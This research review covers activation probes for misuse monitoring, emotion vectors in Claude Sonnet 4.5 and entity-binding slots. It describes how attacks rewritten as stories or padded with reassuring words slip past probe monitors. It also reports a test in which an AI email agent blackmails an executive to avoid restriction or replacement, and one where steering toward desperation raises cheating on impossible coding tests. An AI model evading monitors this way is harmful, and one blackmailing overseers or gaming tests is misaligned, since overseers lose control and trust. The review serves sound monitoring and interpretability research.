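A misuse monitor may have less reason to trust what the text says about who is planning, suffering or describing the harm. A poisoner can claim to be writing a novel, and the name of a tasteless poison would be just as useful to him. A monitor might therefore ignore the role users give themselves and consider what the answer would let a reader do. It would still need to connect the harm to the kind of help requested, not just detect that a request involves poison. For example, telling a potential victim which symptoms to look for would help a poisoner much less than naming a poison.

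### What the probes count as harmful

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the user is planning harm or suffering it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm. One of their positive examples is a complaint that negligence at a construction site endangers everyone there. The writer is a potential victim, but the label is correct because bad advice could have serious consequences. One negative example is a melodramatic argument about dinner in which everyone "starves". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and rated the examples, and the researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from telltale words.

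*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes with a narrower target, requests for help with a cyberattack. The probes read only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Positive examples include requests for how to carry out an SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query. Most negative examples are ordinary chat and coding requests, but some are hard negatives, harmless requests that superficially resemble attacks. For these, security experts wrote or selected questions about past breaches, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training platforms. The researchers also generated longer conversations about security that never turn malicious.

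These hard negatives resemble the toxicologist's case. Someone who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses an attacker's vocabulary, but the attackers are other people and the attack is over. However, the hard negatives differ from the positives in the requested task and the level of detail as well as in roles.

Anthropic labels the whole exchange, including the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a positive as an exchange with harmful content that requires refusal, here content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude models generated the training data from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The researchers began classifying the request and response together because attackers had learned to disguise the responses, for example by having the model call chemical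 reagents "food flavorings". A classifier given only the response could miss what the term stood for.

### Combining scores over a long conversation

A harmful request may occupy a few dozen tokens in an input of almost a million. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on such inputs by inserting attack requests into large collections of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

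The selected probe missed 3%. It passes each token's activation through a small network, then computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights that favour more informative tokens. The highest average becomes the score for the whole input, so harmless text elsewhere does not dilute the signal from an alarming phrase, even in an input of a million tokens.

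Taking the maximum score over windows may make binding harder. A window containing "put in his wife's tea" may not contain "the husband in my novel". The probe can then use the fictional setting only if attention has already carried that information into the vectors inside the window. Later windows cannot lower the maximum.

Anthropic's probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. During training, it averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token cannot trigger an alarm. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. It also uses activations from every layer, which worked better than using fewer layers.

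Labels for whole exchanges also cause a problem when a harmful exchange begins with a harmless question, because ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that question as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score there. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, since exp(6) ≈ 403. Scoring the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This encourages the probe to use context such as "in my novel", provided that the training data contains enough harmless exchanges of that kind.

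### False alarms on defenders and on alarming words

Kramár and colleagues set the alarm threshold by weighting errors according to type. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a hard negative counted less than half as much as a miss. They also tried a stricter version that gave misses a fifth of their original weight. The table compares both versions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself and judged whether it was an attack.

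| Error | Selected probe | Stricter version | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, single security requests | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, escalating conversations | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
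| Missed attacks, rewritten as narratives | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

The selected probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so it still responded partly to the topic. Flash flagged harmless security requests about twice as often as the probe did, even though it had access to the full text and had no activations to pool. Access to the full text evidently doesn't guarantee a correct judgement about who is attacking whom. The figures for conversations are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 conversations and that the probe raised seven false alarms and Flash twelve.

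In the narrative attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack request as a story, and another model checked that the response was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks. A probe that learned to treat fictional framing as a sign that a request is harmless might miss more of them, even if it raised fewer false alarms on requests from real novelists.

Kramár and colleagues do not compare the same probe trained with and without hard negatives, so it is unclear whether training on them helped. The version with the stricter threshold had far fewer false alarms on hard negatives but missed about twice as many short attacks. A low false-alarm rate on hard negatives can therefore come from the threshold alone.

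Probes trained without such examples can do much worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from generic instructions and questions, then tested them on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that use alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. The gap between these rates and the Gemini probe's 6.71% doesn't measure the effect of hard negatives, because the models, domains, thresholds and test prompts all differ.

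Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful words in their test requests, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 8% and 37% because the probes still classified most of the harmless versions as harmful. It recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers rephrased those versions so that they no longer resembled the harmful requests in form. The probes had largely learned to detect a style of instruction, which is a simpler error than confusing someone planning a poisoning with someone who has been poisoned.

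When asked, the models themselves classified ordinary harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. But they did not report asking the models about the bread-making requests or XSTest, where the distinction is harder.

More recent results are mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly outperformed a method that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found by hand that their probe flagged a text in which someone had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they removed the word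 "emergency".

### Same topic, different request

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test because it pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Its probes did well at separating openly harmful requests from XSTest's harmless ones, but on one set of 70 pairs, the probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests at its original threshold.

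A probe can score the harmful request above the harmless one on every topic and still have no single threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about poisons score 9 and 8, while those about lock-picking score 5 and 4. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful lock-picking request also blocks the harmless request about poisons. This happens because the topic changes the score by four points, while whether the request is harmful changes it by only one.

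These pairs change what the user asks for, so they don't isolate the bearer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses harmless prompts that contain several biology terms, which tests vocabulary rather than roles. No published test of a harm probe appears to change only who would harm whom, as the requests from the planner and the potential victim do. None of these studies gives a separate false-alarm rate for requests from victims or for harmless fiction.

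### The case for a cheap first stage

Developers can reasonably tolerate some of these errors in two-stage classification, where a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. If the first stage flags the toxicologist's request, the only immediate consequence is that the stronger classifier checks it too.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the compute used by a two-stage classifier as *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by each stage and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model (their illustrative figure), the second classifier uses as much as the main model, and 5% of harmless traffic reaches the second stage, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the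 main model's compute. Checking all traffic with the second classifier would use 100%.

On this reasoning, the first stage does not need to detect who would do the harm. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI uses a first stage that only determines whether content is about biology. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar case for their high-stakes probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They consider both too weak to act on alone when false alarms affect users directly, but think a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable if a flag only leads to further analysis.

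In Anthropic's month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent to the second stage would therefore have been refused. The system used about 40 times less compute than checking every exchange with one strong classifier, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it added about 1% to compute. Testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 1,700 hours of trying to break the system.

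The reduction in refusals is less clear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's original system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. But the 2026 paper's version of that design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and a two-stage system without probes refused 0.036%, less than the final system's 0.05%. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it reduces compute. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although the paper doesn't give the rate.

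The second stage does not always correct the first stage's mistakes. For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe wrongly gives a toxicologist's exchange a 4 and the classifier gives it a −4, the final score is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, still slightly on the harmful side of zero. Whether the system refuses depends on its threshold.

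Google's design sends a request to a language model only when the probe is uncertain. Requests with low scores pass, and those with scores above an upper threshold count as attacks, so a defender's request with a very high score never reaches the stronger model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone. A combination of the probe and Flash could also outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. A defender's request in the uncertain range does get a second check, but Flash had more false alarms on hard negatives than the probe.

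A missed attack is harder to correct, because requests that the first stage lets through never reach the second. Harmless words can lower a score, so an unbound reading may miss the planner even though it should flag the planner along with everyone else. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the probe responded to the word "jammer" but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and classified the request as low-stakes. Their probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A planner who adds reassuring words could get past the first stage without changing who would poison whom.

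## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5: one direction, several bearers

Researchers built the deception and harm probes to detect whether deception or harm was present, and seldom checked whose it was. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did check this for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions such as desperation, then tested whether those directions differ depending on who has the emotion. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

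### From stories to vectors

The group listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey desperation, for example, through details like a bounced rent check and a trip to the pawn shop.

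The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream over every token from the fiftieth onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion *e* is vₑ = μₑ − μ, where μₑ is the average for that emotion and μ is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction.

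Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the group ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They then removed the top directions, which together accounted for half of the variance, from every emotion vector. For a direction *p* of length one, this replaces *v* with *v* − (*v* · *p*)*p*, so if *p* = (1, 0), then *v* = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The main findings also held without this step.

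This method would produce a vector that doesn't identify the emotion's bearer even if the model represented bearers elsewhere. The "desperate" stories are about many different people, some of whom narrate in the first person, so averaging mostly removes anything specific to one of them. Like the training data for the deception probes, the stories include no role-swapped pairs.

### The emotion at a token

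Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the "operative" emotion at each token, the one most relevant to understanding the current text and predicting what comes next. They tested this with messages whose emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as a user's complaint about a useless answer. Readings at the end of the user's message were weakly correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). Readings at the colon correlated more strongly with the emotions in the reply (*r* = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59).

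Which emotion vector is active also depends on which person the text is referring to. The group wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm friend, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while activity on the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently linked each emotion to the person who felt it. But the same "calm" vector would have been active for anyone else who was calm, so its activity doesn't identify the friend.

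The vector also does not always represent the emotion of the person whose words the model is reading. In one prompt, a user who has taken Tylenol writes that they feel really great and want more. When the dose was 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

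The readings reflected negation more clearly. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar readings at the emotion word, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had fallen almost to zero. A late-layer reading can therefore help show whether the text asserts or denies an emotion, but it doesn't identify the emotion's bearer.

The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion continuously, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in dialogues that began by stating how a character felt. Its accuracy was 76% when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the conversation turned to a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, so the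 researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted its training dialogues. If the model does maintain a lasting emotional state for a character, it may store that state nonlinearly, or keep it at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed.

### Desperation in a blackmail transcript

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is about to restrict its capabilities and is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognized too readily that the scenario was a test and never blackmailed him.

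In the transcript described in most detail, Alex blackmails Kyle. The last column below gives the likely bearer of each emotion, inferred from the text because the vector does not indicate the bearer.

| Passage | "Desperate" vector | Likely bearer |
|---|---|---|
| A news story and the chief executive's praise for Alex | Baseline | Nobody |
| A colleague tells Kyle she saw him with Jessica | Moderate | Kyle, if anyone |
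| Kyle begs her to keep it private | Sharp rise | Kyle |
| An email says the restrictions start in under two hours | Rises as the model takes in the deadline | Alex |
| Alex reasons about the seven minutes left and the affair | Stays elevated | Alex, perhaps also Kyle |
| Alex decides to send Kyle a veiled threat | High | Alex |
| Alex replies to the chief executive's praise | Drops | Nobody |

Anthropic's accompanying summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the vector as representing first another character's desperation and later the assistant's. This interpretation is sensible, but it depends on reading the emails alongside the activations.

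An auditor who saw only the vector's average over the transcript would have much less information. Suppose two 1,000-token transcripts have the invented readings below. In one, Kyle is desperate and Alex is composed, and in the other their states are swapped.

| Transcript | Kyle's emails (200 tokens) | Alex's reasoning (200 tokens) | Other text (600 tokens) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle is desperate | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |
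| Alex is desperate | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.14 |

The auditor could tell from the average that desperation is relevant somewhere in the transcript, and could compare it with other transcripts to see whether 0.14 is unusually high. The auditor could not tell whether Alex or Kyle was desperate, or whether the desperation came before or after the threat. Averaging over Alex's tokens alone would separate these two cases, with readings of 0.1 and 0.6.

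But a high reading on the assistant's tokens can reflect someone else's emotion. In a blackmail transcript, the "angry" vector was active on Kyle's furious message to Jessica and again when the assistant analysed it. In another conversation, a user said they intended to kill themselves. The "desperate" vector was extremely active on that message and throughout the reply, especially where the assistant urged the user to call a crisis line. An auditor who ranked conversations by the "desperate" vector's activity on the assistant's tokens would put this one near the top, although the assistant responded appropriately.

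Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar when they ran some of their vectors on transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning training. Most of the strongest activations came from emotional writing that the task required, such as role-play, or from emotional material in the prompt. Only some appeared to represent the assistant's own response to its situation.

An unbound reading can still help predict behaviour. The group wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail generally had higher "desperate" readings on the prompt, before the assistant had written anything. The sample was small and the correlation imperfect, but an auditor could use such readings to choose which prompts to examine first, without knowing whose desperation they reflect.

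### This speaker and the other speaker

To test whether the model has separate directions for different bearers, the group had it write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. The random choice matters because if the two speakers were usually sad together, a vector for the human's sadness would also capture the assistant's.

The researchers then extracted four vectors for each emotion. They took activations from either the human's or the assistant's turns and grouped them by either the human's or the assistant's emotion. The table shows what each vector represented.

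| Tokens taken from | Vector for the human's emotion | Vector for the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for a desperate human on the human's turns closely resembled the one for a desperate assistant on the assistant's turns, and the two "other speaker" vectors closely resembled each other. If the model had separate directions for "the human is desperate" and "the assistant is desperate", the two vectors for each character would have matched instead. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker ones.

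The pattern was not specific to chats with an assistant. When the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", they obtained very similar vectors, whether they presented the dialogue by itself or as a story told by the assistant. They found no significant direction specific to the assistant's emotions or to the human's. The code they found is relative to who is speaking, like the words "I" and "you".

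A monitor therefore has to combine the vector with the identity of the current speaker. If it pools activations across a whole conversation, it can't tell which speaker an emotion belongs to, even if it reads both the present-speaker and other-speaker directions. As a simple model, let *s* be a present-speaker vector and *o* an other-speaker vector, with subscripts *d* for desperate and *c* for calm.

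| Conversation | Human's turn | Assistant's turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate human, calm assistant | *s*_d + *o*_c | *s*_c + *o*_d | *s*_d + *s*_c + *o*_d + *o*_c |
| Calm human, desperate assistant | *s*_c + *o*_d | *s*_d + *o*_c | *s*_d + *s*_c + *o*_d + *o*_c |

The sums are identical, so a readout of the average is again at chance if the turns are equally long. Reading only the assistant's turn solves the problem, because that turn contains *s*_d only when the assistant is desperate. A developer already knows where each turn begins and ends, so this is a practical way to get a bound reading from a two-party conversation.

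The blackmail test is harder to interpret this way. Several employees' emails arrive inside a single user message, and the assistant then discusses them in its reasoning. While the assistant is thinking about Kyle, "the other speaker" could mean Kyle or the automated system that forwarded his emails, and the two-person dialogues don't show which.

The other-speaker vectors also contain more than the other person's emotion. When the researchers steered the model with them after the greeting "Hi, Claude", it often reacted as if it were talking to someone with that emotion. The vector for an afraid speaker led it to offer reassurance, and the one for an angry speaker led it to apologize. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" had a cosine similarity of 0.355 with the one for "the present speaker is sorry". Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular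 ones. If both vectors have length one, an activation that contains only the present speaker's regret, at strength 1, will give a reading of 0.355 for the other speaker's anger, so a monitor could mistake an apologetic assistant for an angry user.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that these vectors help the model work out how one speaker should react to another. They also mention that Sonnet 4.5 may have written the dialogues more convincingly when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair, in which case some of the overlap would come from the training data for the vectors.

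The researchers found no assistant-specific direction when they compared averaged directions from dialogues the model had written, but they say they cannot rule out a representation that their methods missed. They think the result fits how models are trained. A language model first learns to predict text about all kinds of people and only later learns to play one assistant, so it may reuse the same emotional concepts for everyone.

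Other researchers have begun to check the study on open models. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both models, as in Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Its correlations with pleasantness peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 for Claude. These results make it less likely that emotion vectors are peculiar to one model, but they concern how emotions relate to one another, not who has them. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which documents a separate attempt using Llama 3.1, notes that Anthropic studied only one closed model and did not release its code.

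### What steering settles

To test whether desperation affects what the assistant does, the researchers steered the model throughout the blackmail evaluation. They report exact rates for a harsher version of the scenario, in which the company plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and replace it with a new system, and only Kyle can stop this. Without steering, the early snapshot blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The rates below are for a steering strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

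| Vector | Steering towards it | Steering against it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

The size of these effects, and the way they reverse with the direction of steering, are strong evidence that the vectors influence the assistant's behaviour. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend just on whether the emotion is pleasant. A lower blackmail rate does not always mean better behaviour. Blackmail peaked at a moderate level of "angry" steering and then declined, partly because under stronger steering the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

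These results do not show that the assistant is desperate whenever the "desperate" vector is active. The vector was also active on Kyle's plea, where the text presents Kyle as desperate. When the researchers steered towards "desperate" and asked "How does he feel?" about an unspecified man, the model described someone who was begging and calling constantly. Steering along the same direction can affect both the assistant's actions and its description of a third person, so a causal effect alone cannot identify the bearer.

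Even in the blackmail test, steering might make the assistant treat its own replacement as more urgent, or it might make Kyle seem more desperate and therefore easier to threaten. In one transcript steered towards "desperate", the assistant writes both that it is "fighting for my survival" and that Kyle is "desperate to hide this". Kyle's emails already show him begging, so the model might have made the second remark without steering. The assistant's repeated references to its own death make the first explanation more likely, but that evidence comes from what the model wrote, not from the effect on the blackmail rate.

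Steering only part of the text could help separate these explanations. In a different experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the group steered only the tokens that named certain activities. They then measured the change in each activity's Elo score, a rating calculated from the model's choices. Steering towards "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. The emotion seems to have affected how the model evaluated whatever those tokens described. A similar test could steer only Kyle's emails, then only Alex's reasoning, and compare the blackmail rates.

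Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors during training or deployment, so that a spike in desperation or panic could serve as an early warning. These vectors can reveal something the text does not. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the "desperate" steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript steered towards "desperate", the assistant cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its reasoning.

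Someone who reads a flagged conversation can work out who is desperate. But Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that an alarm could trigger an intervention to calm the model's internal state. Using an unbound reading for this would be riskier than using it to flag conversations, because the suicidal user's message would also trigger the intervention and calm the assistant when urgency was appropriate.

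## Current-entity and prior-entity slots: how one token carries two bearers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has nearly perpendicular directions for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other speaker. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar arrangement for character traits, mainly in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper tested whether a single token's activation can hold the traits of two characters, then whether the model uses both.

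### A probe with several classifiers

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user lists eight characters for a story. Each character is described in four sentences, which imply one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or honest, through what the character does. They recorded the residual stream at layer 45 of the model's 64 layers, at the full stop of each sentence, which gave 32 activations per prompt.

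A full stop in Bob's description may carry both his trait and that of Alice, who came before him, so the probe needs the character as a second input. The multi-slot probe takes this input as a place in the list, such as first or second character, and works in three steps:

1. Each of *K* linear classifiers, called slots, reads the activation *h* and scores all 15 traits. Slot *k* has weights *W*ₖ and gives the scores *z*ₖ = *W*ₖᵀ*h*.
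2. Character *e* has its own routing layer, *R*ₑ, which reads the same activation and gives each slot a share αₑₖ. The shares add up to one.
3. The probe multiplies each slot's scores by its share, adds the results and converts them to probabilities.

As a formula, this is

*p*ₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ *W*ₖᵀ*h*), where αₑ = softmax(*R*ₑᵀ*h*).

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with the largest score getting the largest share.

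Suppose there are two slots and two traits, calm and brave. At a token about Bob, slot 1 scores calm 0 and brave 3, while slot 2 scores calm 3 and brave 0. If Bob's routing layer gives the slots shares of 0.9 and 0.1, his combined scores are 0.3 for calm and 2.7 for brave, which makes "brave" about 92% likely. If Alice's routing layer reverses the shares, the same activation makes "calm" about 92% likely for her.

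During training, each activation appears once for every character introduced so far, with that character's trait as the label. The labels don't specify which slot belongs to which character. This makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 examples per prompt. The researchers trained the classifiers and routing layers together and held out a fifth of the prompts for testing.

### Two directions for the same trait

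The slots represented characters by relative position. The current-entity slot mainly represented the character that the current text describes, and the prior-entity slot mainly represented the character just before. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and did well on the preceding character's. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable much later.

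The table gives the accuracy over all characters and tokens. Random guessing would score 6.7%.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

A simple count roughly explains the first two columns. With one slot, the routing layers have only one option, so the probe gives the same trait for every character at a token. Of the 144 examples, 32 concern the current character. A probe that got those right and guessed the rest would score 32/144 + (112/144)/15, or about 27.4%. Another 28 examples concern the preceding character, and getting those right too would raise the score to about 45.6%. The second slot therefore seems to help mostly by letting the probe identify the preceding character's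 trait.

The two slots use different directions, and the correlation between their weights is only 0.11. Bogdan and Lindsey also calculated the similarity between every pair of trait weights within each slot, such as those for calm and brave, then correlated the two sets of similarities. This correlation would be 1 if the prior-entity directions were a rotated copy of the current-entity ones, because rotation preserves pairwise similarities, but it was 0.34. An auditor therefore can't get a good probe for the preceding character by rotating one for the current character, and would need to train it on suitable examples.

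To test whether the multi-slot design created the pattern, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position and character. These probes had a lower overall accuracy, 50.3%, but showed the same decline from the current character to the preceding one and earlier ones.

The duplicates resemble the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. They carry the trait itself, unlike the ID vectors that Feng and Steinhardt (2024) described in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*

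### No fixed slot for the user or the assistant

In another version, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, with the same relative meaning on both speakers' turns. A third slot held characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier. No slot was specific to one speaker, and the only asymmetry was that traits the user mentioned stayed readable slightly longer.

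The researchers then had each speaker describe themselves in one turn, with the assistant's description beginning "Me" and continuing in the first person. This made no detectable difference to the slots. The researchers also found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or the larger Qwen3-235B.

This is evidence against a fixed place where the model stores the assistant's traits, but the test has limits. The assistant's descriptions came from the same pool as the fictional characters' (it claimed, for example, to wake at dawn without an alarm), so the model may have treated the assistant as one more character. The test also used traits mentioned in a game, which are different from aims the model is acting on.

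Models have representations specific to the Assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a core of features that the Assistant shares with the personas it role-plays but not with characters in the stories it writes. Such features could help a monitor determine which kind of character is speaking, but the monitor would still have to connect a trait such as dishonesty to that character.

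The slots may also be less clearly structured outside these experiments. Bogdan and Lindsey report that the clear structure broke down when a single turn described several characters, and that the additional slots varied between model families. Only the distinction between the current and preceding character held in every format and model they tested.

### Which questions depend on which slot

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests of whether the model uses the preceding character's trait. Each test had 200 trials and used lists of six characters, with sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Three of the tests used patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

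In the first test, the model had to name the character who came after Alice. The correct answer was Bob. The researchers swapped Alice and Carol in a second prompt, so the correct answer became David. They then copied only Bob's and David's activations from the second prompt into the first. Bob and David were in the same positions in both prompts, but David's tokens now carried the information that Alice came just before him. The model shifted towards answering "David".

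Attention compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, then copies the value from positions that match. Replacing the keys had a larger effect than replacing the values, so the model seems to find the answer by searching for a token whose preceding character is Alice.

In the second test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. The researchers used steering instead of patching, because Bob's activations from a prompt with a conflict might already contain the model's conclusion that a conflict exists. From 1,000 lists, they calculated *v*(*x*), the average activation at a trait word when the preceding character had trait *x*. They then added 0.1 × (*v*(uncool) − *v*(tall)) at the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, to shift the preceding character's represented trait from tall to uncool. This made the model more likely to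 report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. Steering worked at the input to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process positions separately, but not on the keys and values.

The other two tests required facts about one character. The model had to determine whether anyone in the list was tall in one test and name the tall character in the other. The table compares changes to a character's own tokens with changes to the next character's tokens, which hold the copy.

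| Question | Change on the character's own tokens | Change on the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large shift in the answer | Clear shift in the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clean effect | More or fewer reports of conflict, depending on direction |
| Is anyone tall? | More likely to answer yes | Virtually no effect |
| Who is the tall character? | Shift to the other name | No effect |

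The result for "Is anyone tall?" is especially informative because one tall character is enough for a yes. If the model used the copy at all, a copy of "tall" on Bob's tokens should have raised the probability of that answer. In the last test, the copy contradicted Alice's own tokens, which still described her as tall. The lack of an effect there shows that the model relies on the original when both are available, but it doesn't rule out that the model could sometimes use the copy.

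*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found a compatible result in longer problems in which characters or objects change state. The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than keeping an updated record of the world from token to token.

### Two facts on one word

Some sentences nearly force a model to store two bindings at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." They then had models complete a sentence about what one of the two people prepares or consumes. For example, the correct answer for what Bob prepares is drinks.

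In these models, attention only looks backwards, so the vector for "prepares" can't contain "food", which comes later. The word "food" is the first position where the model can combine either person's action with its object. But the three roles that Zhang and McCoy decoded from one full stop are not enough here. With *s*, *v* and *o* as the role vectors for subject, verb and object, the first sentence becomes

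*s* ⊗ Alice + *v* ⊗ prepares + *s* ⊗ Bob + *v* ⊗ consumes + *o* ⊗ food.

Swapping Alice and Bob leaves the sum unchanged. The representation shows that both are subjects and that someone prepares food, but not who prepares it. To answer correctly, the model also has to link each person to a verb.

The researchers tested 100 pairs of sentences with four questions each. Random guessing between the two objects scores 50%, but even a score of 75% is not evidence of success, because a model that stored only one of the two facts about each object would get two questions right and, on average, guess one of the other two correctly.

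Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models also struggled, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where a model can store each fact at a different name. Since the content is the same in all three versions, the difficulty seems to come from having two bindings at one token.

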